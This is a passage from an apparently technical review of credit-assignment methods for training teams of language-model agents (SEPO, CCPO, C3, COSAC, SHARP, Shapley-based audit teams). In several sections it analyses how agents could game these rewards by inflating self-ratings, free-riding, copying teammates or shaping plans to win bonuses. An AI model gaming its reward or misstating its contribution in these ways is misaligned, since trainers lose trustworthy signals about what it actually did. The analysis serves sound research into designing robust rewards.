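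0.02q − 0.02(1 − q) = 0.02(2q − 1).

The Thinker gains on average only if the team succeeds more often than it fails. At a success rate of 80%, its average gain is 0.012. At 50% it gains nothing, and at 30% it loses 0.008.

An agent can also raise its own weight by lowering its partner's rating, because the two weights add up to 1. If the Thinker also rates the Solver 0, its weight rises from 0.6 to 0.75. SEPO thus rewards an agent for rating itself high and its partner low on problems the team usually solves, and for doing the opposite on problems the team usually fails.

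An agent that can estimate the team's chances does best by rating itself high when the answer is probably right and low when it is probably wrong. Its self-ratings could then accurately forecast the team's success without containing any information about who contributed what. The Thinker could write nothing useful, notice that the Solver's answer looks right and claim most of the credit.

The penalty after failures works only if the agents rate each other before learning the verifier's verdict. An agent that knew the verdict could claim credit after every success and deny responsibility after every failure.

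### What group centering cancels

Suppose the Thinker now inflates its self-rating to 1 in all four runs. Each weight is 0.6, the same as the group average, so every bonus is zero.

The Thinker still has an incentive to start inflating its rating. If it does so in only one of four successful runs, the weights are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.525. The inflated run gets a bonus of 0.075 and the others get −0.025 each, so training makes the higher rating more likely. This continues until the Thinker gives itself the top rating every time. The bonuses then vanish, and the ratings no longer distinguish one run from another.

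### When the cap of 0.2 fails

The bonus stays between −1 and 1, so ratings can change a reward by at most 0.2. Every success earns at least 0.8 and every failure at most −0.8, so even inflated ratings cannot make a wrong answer earn more than a right one.

That cap applies to the reward, but training uses the advantage, which GRPO and GSPO usually compute by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the example with one inflated run, the four rewards are 1.015, 0.995, 0.995 and 0.995. Their mean is 1 and their sample standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

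In a group with one right run, three wrong runs and no bonuses, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1, and the advantages are again 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. So when all four runs succeed, a slightly higher self-rating is reinforced as strongly as being the only run to solve the problem. Reducing the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.02 would not change this, because the spread of the rewards would shrink by the same factor.

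*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this cancellation for another method, which adds a small extra reward to one based on a majority vote over a model's answers. When every answer agrees with the majority, the coefficient on the extra reward approximately cancels out. It generally doesn't cancel in groups with mixed outcomes, where SEPO's ratings would have only a small effect.

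Groups in which every attempt has the same outcome are common when a model is good at its training problems. If the Olmo pair solved 87% of them, as it does on MATH500, at least 0.87⁴ = 57% of groups of four would contain only successes, and more if some problems were harder than others. These groups provide no training signal under plain shared reward, so under SEPO their signal would come entirely from the ratings.

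Leaving out the division would restore the cap. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that doing so improved results when rewards were noisy and closely spaced, as self-ratings probably are. A trainer could also apply the bonuses only in groups that contain both successes and failures.

Even if the trainer never updates the ratings, the Thinker's reasoning still affects how the Solver rates it. Training could then favor reasoning that impresses the Solver by sounding authoritative or thorough.

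### Evidence that self-ratings inflate

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to complete a task and then grade their own work, with no verifier and the grade as the whole reward. On summarization, the grades ended up about 0.92 above measured quality on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models gave grades that didn't affect the reward, the gap was still about 0.55 on summarization, but close to zero on arithmetic and on classifying movie reviews.

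SEPO should be much safer than this, because a wrong answer always lowers the reward by more than a rating can raise it. But Africa and Ting's Mistral model reached 75% accuracy on arithmetic while still inflating its grades, so good test scores can't show that SEPO's ratings weren't inflated. Finding out would require tracking the ratings during training and checking whether self-ratings rose on problems where the agent's contribution had not.

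### Whether the agents stopped free-riding

In their one check beyond accuracy, Li and colleagues deleted the Thinker's message in three pairs trained with CCPO and tested the Solver alone on MATH500.

| Base model | Shared reward, full pair | CCPO, full pair | CCPO, Solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |

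In the smallest pair, the Solver solved 23 more problems with the Thinker's message than without it, which is good evidence that it used the message. In the other two pairs, the differences were 7 and 8 problems out of 500, so those Thinkers may have contributed very little.

In the two larger pairs, the CCPO-trained Solver working alone also did about as well as the full pair trained with shared reward. Most of CCPO's small lead there could therefore come from a stronger Solver rather than a more useful Thinker. That would make sense if CCPO also trains the Solver on its solo answers.

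An earlier version of the paper also plotted each agent's rewards. When the joint and solo answers were both right, CCPO gave the Solver more credit than the Thinker, which the paper described as closer to human intuition. This gap follows from the formula, since Δ is zero in those cases, and would appear even if training had not changed the Thinker.

Neither check compares free-riding under the two rules, because the removal test wasn't run on pairs trained with shared reward. If removing the Thinker made those pairs fail just as many more problems, CCPO would not have made the Thinker any more useful. The test also can't detect a Solver that free-rides by copying the Thinker's solution. Detecting that would require reading the messages, as Zhang and colleagues did with ReMA's blank turns, or measuring how much the Solver adds to what the Thinker has written.

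## Replacing one message and running the dialogue to its end

CCPO's removal credit works for the Thinker but not for the Solver. C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation) measures replacement credit instead. It replaces a message rather than removing its author, then re-runs the dialogue to its end. The same rule therefore covers every speaker, including the one who submits the answer.

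### The algorithm

Chen and colleagues train a team by repeating these steps:

1. Run the team under its current policy and record everything that each speaker reads and writes.
2. Go back to the point just before a message and sample n messages from that speaker, all in response to exactly the same text.
3. Insert each message in turn and let the later speakers finish the dialogue c times. The message's value is the average of its c final rewards.
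4. Subtract the average value of the other n − 1 messages. The difference is the message's advantage.
5. Do this at every speaker's turn, then update the policy.

Suppose a planner advises a partner on the ELLIPSE problem, whose answer is 1,260. The trainer samples four messages from the planner, and the partner writes four answers after each message.

| Planner's message | Right answers | Value | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
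|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and E both appear twice, so divide 7! by 2! × 2! | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Check which letters repeat | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.58 | +0.17 |
| Count the arrangements of seven letters | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| L appears twice, so divide 7! by 2! | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |

The third message led to a right answer half the time, but its advantage is negative because the planner's other messages did better on average.

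Chen and colleagues used a smaller tree in their training runs. A Reasoner writes two plans, and an Actor writes four answers to each. The trainer uses the eight final rewards to score both speakers. If the first plan leads to three right answers and the second to one, the first plan scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the second −0.5. The trainer compares each of the Actor's answers only with the average of the other three answers to the same plan. After the first plan, each right answer scores 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 and the wrong one −1. After the second, the right answer scores 1 and each wrong one −0.33.

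The Actor therefore gets no extra credit for receiving a good plan, which would have mattered for ReMA's blank turns. In the earlier example, the pair succeeded after a good plan 80% of the time if the reasoning agent stayed blank and 90% if it did the work. Both rates were above the 50% baseline, so both turns became more likely. With one sample of each turn and accurate success rates, C3 would give the blank turn −0.1 and the working turn +0.1.

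### Copying under C3

In the three-speaker dialogue about the knockout tournament, the chance of success is 0.8 once the Finder has stated the insight. At the Repeater's turn, a copy of the insight and a plain agreement both lead to 0.8, so neither earns more credit than the other. The copy doesn't reduce the Finder's credit, because the trainer measures that credit by rerunning the dialogue from the Finder's own turn. The Claimer's "leave that part to me" earns nothing, since a colleague solves that part in the runs where the Claimer says something else.

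A confident or long message gets credit only if it raises the final reward more than the alternatives do. C3 can't correct a speaker whose sampled messages are all equally empty, as the Agreer's were.

### When the credit is unbiased

The credit is unbiased if, averaged over many repetitions, it equals the expected reward after the message minus the expected reward over everything the speaker might have written there. The main condition, stated in the paper's title, is that the trace is the state. This means that when the trainer restores the recorded text and inserts a message, the rest of the dialogue must have the same probabilities as if the speaker had originally written that message. The condition holds if the team members read only the problem, fixed instructions and earlier messages, and the trainer records all of them.

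The trainer must also sample the alternatives independently from the current policy, run them separately, and fix the number of continuations in advance. A trainer who stopped as soon as a message led to one success would overrate it, recording an average reward of 0.69 for a message that succeeds half the time. When the conditions hold, a message cannot affect its own baseline, so C3 is gradient-correct.

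Chen and colleagues sort systems into three cases. In the recorded case, the trainer restores everything relevant from the trace, such as tool results, memory contents and decisions about who speaks next. In the resampled case, a random component such as a noisy tool runs again each time, which adds noise but no bias. In the hidden-state case, something that affects the rest of the run is neither recorded nor resampled, and the guarantee fails. For example, if the trainer rewinds the transcript but not an agent's private notes, the agent may already have the solution when it tries an alternative, which would make a poor message look harmless.

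The environment outside the dialogue can also hold hidden state, though a trainer can sometimes rebuild it. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) studied coding agents that edit files and run commands, switching to a different model partway through each task. After an early switch, the original log matched only 3% of the remaining steps when switching in one direction and 8% in the other. When the same model continued, the log matched 27% and 74%, so part of the mismatch was ordinary variation between runs. The low match rates are a warning about frozen transcripts, which assume that the old log still applies. However, re-executing the recorded commands in a fresh container restored the intended state in 707 of 708 branches. This method would not work for a live website or a human user.

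Even feeding the complete text back in doesn't restore a model's internal state exactly, because rounding depends on how the software batches its work. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on credit estimates for single tokens where the model's top two choices were close. Feeding the text back in changed an estimate's sign (positive, zero or negative) 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating the run from the stored internal state. Most changes were to or from zero, and they averaged about zero, so re-feeding added noise but no detectable bias. Software whose rounding doesn't depend on batching removed the difference. The problem is probably smaller for C3, which compares whole messages.

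### What deletion measures

Chen and colleagues criticize agent ablation because it measures the value of the agent's presence, while training needs the value of the message the agent chose. Suppose the ELLIPSE planner's messages lead to success 62.5% of the time on average, while the partner alone succeeds 50% of the time. The third message has a value of 0.5, so its removal credit is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Its C3 credit, averaged over many draws of the alternatives, is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. Every message at that turn scores 0.125 higher under removal than under C3. More runs would measure this offset more precisely but wouldn't shrink it.

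They call the offset a bias, and it is one if the credit is meant to measure what a message was worth. It would also distort comparisons between speakers, because each turn has its own offset. But it does not bias training, because it is the same whichever message the speaker writes and so, by the baseline argument, cancels from the expected update. In practice, the drawback of using deletion as a baseline is that it adds noise.

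To measure the offset, Chen and colleagues used an untrained team in which a Reasoner plans, an Actor solves and a Verifier checks and submits the answer. For each of 150 MATH500 questions, they sampled four plans from the Reasoner and four continuations of each plan, and also ran the dialogue with the plan deleted. Replacing the plan with a fixed placeholder instead of deleting it made no detectable difference (p = 0.92).

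The average offset was close to zero in the two groups with a reported signed mean. It was +0.02 at the 52 points where the final answer depended strongly on the plan and the plans had different success rates. It was −0.01 at the 23 points where the answer depended on the plan but the plans did equally well, and exactly zero at 22 of those points.

Individual offsets were larger, averaging 0.20 in absolute value at the 52 points and 0.135 at the other 98. Much of this could be chance. If the deleted-plan figure also came from four runs, chance would produce a typical error of about 0.2 on a question that the team solves half the time. The small signed average suggests that this Reasoner's presence added very little, even at the points where its plans seemed to matter most.

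### A learned critic against actual continuations

COMA's critic avoids extra runs by predicting the value of each alternative. C3 runs the alternatives, so its data can be used to check how accurate such a critic's predictions would be. Chen and colleagues sampled 500 decision points from the untrained Reasoner–Actor pair, with four plans at each point and four continuations of each plan. They trained a small language model on 400 of the points to predict a plan's average reward from the problem and the plan, then tested it on the other 100.

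As a reference, they ran each test plan 16 more times. They then measured the rank correlation between each method's ordering of the four plans at a point and the reference ordering, leaving out points where every plan tied. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Ranking compared with the 16-run reference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Learned critic | 0.29 |
| C3 with four continuations per plan | 0.69 |
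| A second set of 16 continuations per plan | 0.73 |

The last row is a rough ceiling, since even two careful measurements rank plans of similar quality differently. C3 comes close to it with a quarter as many runs. The critic falls well short, even with up to four times as much training data. A larger critic might do better, and a critic needs no extra runs once trained, but one that ranks messages this poorly would often reward the wrong message.

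Many methods use a simpler critic that predicts only the reward expected before the speaker writes. They subtract the same prediction from the reward of every alternative message, which can reduce noise but doesn't show which message is better.

### Why early turns become hard to credit

With n alternatives and c continuations of each, the variance that chance adds to a C3 advantage is

(σ² / c) × n / (n − 1),

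where σ² is the variance of the final reward after a given message. The message's own average contributes σ²/c, and the average of the others contributes σ²/(c(n − 1)). In the ELLIPSE table σ² is at most 0.25, so the standard error can reach √(0.25/4 × 4/3) = 0.29. The advantages of +0.17 and −0.17 could easily be luck.

For a fixed number of runs, using fewer alternatives reduces noise. With 16 runs, the variance is 0.25σ² for two alternatives, 0.33σ² for four and 0.57σ² for eight. But two alternatives allow only one comparison.

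The number of agents does not appear in the formula. Chen and colleagues tested the formula on teams with 2 to 10 turns, and the measured noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times the prediction. Longer dialogues are still harder to handle, partly because a fixed budget has to cover more turns. Eight alternatives spread over five turns average fewer than two per turn, and C3 has nothing to subtract at a turn with only one.

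The second difficulty remains even when every turn gets the same budget. Chen and colleagues measured reliability by splitting each message's four continuations into two pairs, ranking the messages once with each pair, and correlating the two rankings. The table gives the results for each team's opening turn. The signal is the variance of the messages' true values, and the noise is the variance of an average over four continuations.

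| Team | Turns | Reliability | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner and Actor | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Reasoner, Actor and Verifier | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Reasoner and Actor, two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Chain of five agents | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Chain of ten agents | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

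The noise roughly doubles from the two-agent team to the ten-agent chain, but the signal falls by a factor of about 25. In the ten-agent chain, a Reader first restates the problem. The nine agents that then work on it, including a Critic, a Checker and a Verifier, can all see the consequences of a poor restatement or ignore the restatement. The team succeeds about equally often whichever restatement the Reader writes.

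Each half of the split averages two runs, so its noise variance is twice the figure in the table, and reliability should be roughly

signal / (signal + 2 × noise).

The formula gives 0.077 / (0.077 + 0.046) = 0.63 for the two-agent team and 0.03 for the ten-agent chain. By the same formula, ranking the Reader's messages as reliably as the two-agent Reasoner's would take over 100 continuations per message in each half, instead of two.

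The low reliability does not mean that C3 is wrong about the Reader, because if every restatement works equally well, the correct credits are all zero and the measured credits are mostly luck. Later turns in the same chain may have more influence, but Chen and colleagues measured only the opening ones. The results also suggest that role matters more than the number of turns. The Reasoner and Actor, with two turns each, had a reliability of 0.46, well above that of the three-turn team with a Verifier.

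### Training results

Chen and colleagues trained the Reasoner–Actor pair with C3, MAPPO and MAGRPO, using 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization) uses a learned critic. MAGRPO, a form of shared reward, gives both agents the same advantage, based on how the final reward compares with those of other complete runs. Each method used eight scored final answers per problem. The main experiment limited messages to 512 tokens. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs.

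| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

On MATH500, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.28 points, with a 95% interval from 7.48 to 9.08. This is a much clearer result than CCPO's lead over shared reward. The differences on the other three tests were not statistically significant. The untrained model already scored near the maximum on CMATH and GSM8K, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

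C3's lead on MATH500 may reflect the 512-token limit more than mathematical ability. In a second experiment with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained pair scored 88.5 on MATH500, higher than any trained pair in the first experiment. C3 raised this to 89.5 and MAPPO to 88.9. MAGRPO reached 89.0 before its training collapsed, after which it scored 1.9. C3's lead over MAGRPO's score before the collapse was half a point, compared with more than 8 points under the 512-token limit.

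C3 may simply have been better at teaching the agents to finish within 512 tokens. The MAPPO implementation also divides each advantage by the message's length, and C3's does not. This difference could affect how quickly agents learn to be brief.

C3 did better on some of the other tests with the longer limit. On AMC23 it scored 81.1, against 78.3 for MAPPO and 75.8 for the untrained pair. Averaged over four tests, C3 gained 2.26 points over the untrained pair and MAPPO gained 1.17. This experiment trained only one model per method, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

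### The cost of counterfactual runs

C3 used fewer training tokens than MAPPO or MAGRPO. With the longer limit, it used 120.0 million, compared with 191.9 million for MAPPO and 213.6 million for MAGRPO. With the three-agent team and the shorter limit, it used 418.4 million, compared with 616.1 million for MAPPO and 703.1 million for MAGRPO.

C3 uses fewer tokens than MAPPO because it reuses the early messages. Two plans with four answers each take 10 messages, while eight separate runs of the pair take 16. That is 37.5% fewer messages, almost exactly the percentage reduction in tokens. The drawback is less variety, since C3 tries two plans per problem and the other methods try eight.

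Re-running a long dialogue separately from every turn takes far more computation. With four alternative messages per turn and four continuations of each, the ten-agent chain would need about 760 messages per problem, whereas eight ordinary runs need 80. Most of the continuation messages would follow the early turns, which may be the hardest to credit, based on the evidence above.

Resetting an external environment adds to the computing time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, trained a single software agent by restoring its files at up to four points in each run and trying one alternative at each. This took 321 hours of GPU time, compared with 188 for GRPO with the same number of ordinary runs. They also had to restrict training to tasks that behaved consistently when repeated. The counterfactual method still did better when GRPO trained for as long on the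 same hardware, solving 41.7% of a standard set of software problems compared with GRPO's 36.7%.

Trainers could need fewer runs if the runs were better matched. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) reused the original continuation's random numbers when they ran the alternative. Later steps unaffected by the change then tend to come out the same way, so less of the difference in reward is due to chance. For a single search agent, this cut the share of credits with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%.

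### COSAC: estimating shares by regression

In some systems the expensive step is scoring the answer, for example when it requires a laboratory test or a large judge model. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, therefore score only the original runs and estimate what the alternatives would have earned. Their method first fits a sum with one term per agent,

team reward ≈ φ₁(a₁) + φ₂(a₂) + … + φ_K(a_K),

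where a₁ is what the first agent did and φ₁(a₁) is its estimated share of the reward. The fit is a ridge regression, an ordinary linear regression that pulls uncertain estimates toward zero.

Later agents react to earlier ones, so COSAC still generates continuations after a message and after alternatives to it, then scores them with the fitted sum. An agent's credit is the predicted reward after its message minus the average predicted reward after the alternatives. The credit includes the agent's own share and the effect on what later agents do.

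A regression can't learn a separate value for every possible text, so messages have to go into groups. On multiple-choice science questions, Deshmukh and colleagues grouped them by the answer chosen. In one run, four agents answered A, D, D and A, and A was correct. Shared reward gave each agent an advantage of −0.016, while COSAC gave them +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138. But with this grouping, a last speaker who reasons independently to A gets exactly the same credit as one who copies a teammate's A.

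The sum also fails when contributions depend on each other. In the earlier example, the formula and the number raise success from 0.2 to 1.0, but only together. If each speaker independently supplies its half in 50% of runs, the best-fitting sum assigns 0.4 to each half. The number actually adds 0.8 when the formula is present and nothing otherwise. COSAC would therefore reward the second speaker for the number even when the first had failed to supply the formula.

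Deshmukh and colleagues can fix this by adding a term for each pair of actions. In a two-agent game where the reward depended only on whether the two choices matched in parity, these terms raised the share of variation explained from 18% to 64%. However, the number of terms grows quickly with the number of agents, and when the actions did not interact, the extra terms made the second agent's credit less accurate. COSAC computes credit entirely from predictions, so it gives the correct gradient only if the fitted model predicts the relevant differences in reward correctly. Otherwise, an agent can gain by writing messages for which the regression predicts too much reward.

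COSAC outperformed C3 in comparisons by Deshmukh and colleagues. On ten science questions with four small models, where the reward depended on agreeing on the right answer, the average reward during training was 0.72 for COSAC, 0.66 for shared reward and 0.56 for C3. But Deshmukh and colleagues allowed each method about the same number of scored answers and counted every C3 re-run against that limit, so C3 had two original runs per update and the others had eight. The tree that Chen and colleagues used for two agents needs no more scored answers than eight ordinary runs, so how much the re-runs disadvantage C3 under such a limit depends partly on how the trainer arranges them.

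On ten programming tasks, Deshmukh and colleagues compared COSAC only with shared reward. Average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with shared reward (p = 0.051), but one task, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81% of the gain. In 22 of 30 paired runs, both methods finished with the same reward. COSAC also used a learning rate four times as high, to make up for its smaller advantages.

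## Shapley credit in a search team and an audit team

Two training methods from 2026 base their rewards on the Shapley value, but only one computes it. SHARP (Shapley-based hierarchical attribution for reinforcement policy), which does not, trains a team to answer questions by searching the web. A planner divides the question into subtasks and calls a worker for each one. The worker searches, reads pages and reports back, and the planner writes the final answer. One language model plays every role, with different instructions for each.

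### What SHARP computes

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), the paper on SHARP, starts from the Shapley value of a worker m,

φ_m = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {m}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S of the other agents and w(S) is the Shapley weight. Evaluating every group would cost too much, so SHARP instead computes

credit of m = R(run) − R(run with m masked).

SHARP computes removal credit, the one term of the Shapley sum in which S contains everyone else. That term has a weight of only 1/n. SHARP never tests a smaller group, so two workers who find the same fact can both receive zero. It needs one masked run per worker, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of workers, although Zhang's survey of agent teams describes SHARP as "Shapley sampling" that requires a combinatorially growing amount of computation.

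*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar substitution for agents that negotiate payments with each other and receive no training. It puts the removal difference inside the Shapley sum. Because the weights add up to 1, the sum equals that difference.

SHARP masks a worker's report and has the planner answer again. The rest of the run appears to stay unchanged, which creates the same problem as a frozen transcript. Suppose the task is to find where a film's director was born. The first worker finds the director's name, and the planner includes it in its request to the second worker, which finds the birthplace. If SHARP masks the first report, the second report still contains the birthplace, so the first worker gets zero credit even though the second search depended on its work.

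The paper gives two real examples. In one, the question was what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. A worker found the figure of 92%, and the planner submitted it. When the worker's report was masked, the planner answered 85% from memory, so the worker's credit was 1 − 0 = 1.

The other question asks which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet, and the planner answered accordingly and scored 0. With the report masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which matched the reference answer and scored 1. The worker's credit was therefore 0 − 1 = −1. Removal credit penalized accurate information here because it depends on the verifier's scores.

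### SHARP's results

The strongest baseline, MATPO (multi-agent tool-integrated policy optimization), trains a planner and workers with a shared reward. The table gives scores for versions based on the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | MATPO | SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 30.81 | 32.56 |

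The paper's abstract reports larger gains, of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over multi-agent systems. These are relative to the average score of each group of baselines, and both groups include an untrained system. The gain over MATPO alone is 5.7%.

More than half of the gain over MATPO comes from MuSiQue, whose questions chain several simple lookups. MuSiQue is also the only one of the four tests that supplied training questions. Its test set has 200 questions, so SHARP's lead of 3.76 points amounts to seven or eight questions, and each score has a sampling error of up to 3.5 points.

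Further training runs gave individual credit to only some of the agents. On MuSiQue, the team scored 47.00 without individual credit, 47.60 when only the planner received it, 48.00 when only the workers did, and 50.76 when both did. *Who Deserves the Reward?* interprets this as synergy, because crediting the planner or the workers alone added 0.6 or 1.0 points, while crediting both added 3.76. But 0.6 and 1.0 points are only one or two questions, so these scores can't distinguish synergy from chance.

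Computing the credit also raised the time per training batch from about 684 seconds to 1,345 seconds, so a team trained without the credit could have taken almost twice as many steps in the same time.

SHARP also increased the share of workers the paper calls useful, meaning their credit is positive, from 11.03% to 12.96%. The share it calls harmful, meaning their credit is negative, fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. Some workers in each group must be there by chance, because the planner writes a new answer after the masking. If a report makes no difference, the new answer is as likely to turn a failure into a success as the reverse. Subtracting the harmful share from the useful share cancels this effect on average, and the difference rose from 5.55 to 8.56 percentage points. This rise is weaker evidence of improvement than better answers would be, because SHARP trains directly on these credits.

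The other 83% of workers had zero credit, and the paper suggests that many were redundant. Some probably were, but a worker can't earn positive credit in a run that ends with a wrong answer, and the trained team still gets about half of the MuSiQue questions wrong. A worker can also get zero credit if the planner repeated its finding in a later request.

### How a planner could raise its own bonus

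SHARP's reward for every agent is 0.9 times the team reward, plus 0.9 times the agent's individual credit, plus 0.1 times a score for making valid tool calls. The planner's individual credit is a bonus based on its workers:

planner's bonus = λ × average over workers of max(credit, 0),

where λ is a fixed scale. Negative credits count as zero, so the bonus never penalizes the planner for calling a harmful worker. This matters less than it might seem. Since answers score 0 or 1, a worker's credit can be negative only in a run that fails, and there the planner already loses the team reward.

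The bigger problem is in successful runs, where each credit is either 1 or 0. The bonus is then λ times the share of workers whose reports were necessary for the right answer. The table shows the bonus with λ = 1 for five plans that all lead to the right answer.

| Plan | Answer with each report masked | Planner's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| One search finds the needed fact | Wrong | 1 |
| Two searches find different facts, both needed | Wrong, wrong | 1 |
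| Two searches in a chain, with the first result repeated in the second request | Right, wrong | 0.5 |
| Two searches confirm the same fact | Right, right | 0 |
| The planner writes down the answer, then has a worker check it | Right | 0 |

A planner loses the whole bonus if it double-checks a fact, because either report alone would have been enough. It also loses the bonus if it writes down the information it already has before it calls a worker. The formula therefore rewards plans that fail when any single report is missing.

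This incentive can outweigh accuracy. Suppose one planner writes down what it knows and is right 90% of the time, with or without its worker's report. Another planner leaves everything to the worker and is right 80% of the time with the report and never without it. If we ignore the tool score, the first planner's reward is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second's is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. Training would favor the second planner even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

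The bonus isn't gradient-correct, because the planner's own writing affects the masked score that SHARP subtracts. The higher test scores make it unlikely that the planner exploited this on a large scale. Masking all the workers' reports before and after training would test for this directly, by showing whether the planner had become less able to answer without them. With individual credit, the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100, which could mean that the planner dropped useless searches or useful checks.

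### The cost of an exact Shapley value

Computing exact Shapley values for n agents requires a score for each of the 2^n possible groups, and in a dialogue each group may need a new run. Yang and colleagues propose a standard way to reduce the number of runs. The trainer draws M random joining orders, adds the agents one at a time in each order, and averages what each agent adds. The estimate is correct on average and takes about M × n runs.

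| Agents | Masked runs for removal credit | Groups for exact Shapley values | Runs for 100 sampled orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 300 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 500 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,000 |

With 100 orders, sampling takes fewer runs than scoring every group only once a team has about ten agents. In smaller teams, the sampled orders repeat the same few groups, so a trainer would do better to score every group and use the remaining runs to retest groups with noisy scores.

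Yang and colleagues suggest that a few hundred samples are enough to rank agents reliably. In the frozen tournament dialogue, the Finder adds 0.6 in half of the orders and nothing in the other half, so its contribution has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 sampled orders, the standard error of its Shapley value would be 0.03, or a tenth of the value. Random variation between runs would increase this error.

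Their framework is a proposal, which they have not tested in experiments. After a successful run, it divides each agent's Shapley value among that agent's messages. A judge labels a message +1 if it pushes in the same direction as the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it pushes against it, and 0 if it is neutral. The reward for a message is

φ × [1/k + λ × (label − the agent's average label)],

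where φ is the agent's Shapley value, k is its number of messages, and λ here sets how much the labels matter. Suppose an agent with a Shapley value of 0.6 writes one useful message and two empty ones, and λ is 0.3. The useful message earns 0.32 and the empty ones earn 0.14 each. Padding does not increase the agent's total, but each empty message still has a positive reward, so training reinforces it unless the trainer subtracts a baseline.

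Failed runs have no reward to divide, so a judge uses binary search to find the first message that put the team off track, which takes about four checks for 16 messages. The trainer then teaches the agent that wrote the message to prefer a corrected version. Yang and colleagues also want to reward teammates who repair a mistake, but binary search is reliable only if the team stays off track after the first error. If a teammate repairs one mistake and the team later makes another, the search can miss the first.

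### An audit team whose answer is a list

If a team's answer is a list that combines what its members submitted, a trainer can calculate exact Shapley values without rerunning any agent. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams that look for contradictions in software documentation, with 20 contradictions planted in each project's documentation. A member's claim names two passages and quotes the conflicting text, and the team's answer contains every distinct claim its members made. To score the team without one member, the trainer leaves out the claims that only this member submitted. A team of four has 16 possible groups of members, counting the empty group, and a computer can score them all almost instantly.

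He and colleagues illustrate the method with three members and four true findings. A true claim adds 1/4 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.25/4 = 0.0625. Members 1 and 2 both report the finding p1. Claims marked w are wrong.

| Member | Claims | Own-success reward | Team reward | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1, p2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 2 | p1, w1 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
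| 3 | w2, w3, w4 | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 |
| Sum | | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

Own-success reward scores each member's list separately, so members 1 and 2 both receive the full 0.25 for p1, even though p1 counts only once toward the team's score. Team reward gives member 3 as much as the others, even though all of member 3's claims are wrong. Shapley credit splits the 0.25 for p1 evenly between members 1 and 2, at 0.125 each, and counts each wrong claim against the member that made it.

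As in the tournament dialogue, only the first of a claim's k reporters to join adds the claim's value, so each reporter gets 1/k of it. With this score, the claims don't affect each other's value, so a member's credit is the sum of its shares.

Shapley credit reduces the incentive to copy, because it splits the credit for a duplicated finding, but it does not remove that incentive, as He et al. write that it does. If member 2 copied p1 from member 1, member 2 still receives 0.125 for a claim that did not change the team's answer. Shapley credit also splits blame, so if member 1 copied w2, member 3's penalty for that claim would fall by half.

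To return some credit to the source, each member passes half of any positive credit to the members whose messages it cites. A member that copies a message without citing it keeps all of its credit. In a version of the task where each member could open only part of the documentation, this rule made no clear difference. After 20 training steps, F1 (explained below) had risen by 3.0 percentage points with the rule and 2.5 without it.

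### When an extra claim is worth making

The team reward determines how confident a member should be before it adds a claim. Suppose the team has made r distinct claims, h of them true, and there are t true findings in total. Let q be the probability that the next claim is true.

- Recall is h/t, the share of findings that the team reported. A wrong claim costs nothing, so it pays to add a claim whenever q > 0.
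- Precision is h/r, the share of claims that are true. F1 combines recall and precision and equals 2h/(r + t). After the new claim its expected value is 2(h + q)/(r + t + 1), which is higher than before exactly when q > h/(r + t), or half the current F1.
- The score in the example adds 1/t for a true claim and subtracts c/t for a wrong one. The expected change is positive when q > c(1 − q), or q > c/(1 + c). The threshold is 0.2 for c = 0.25 and one-third for c = 0.5.

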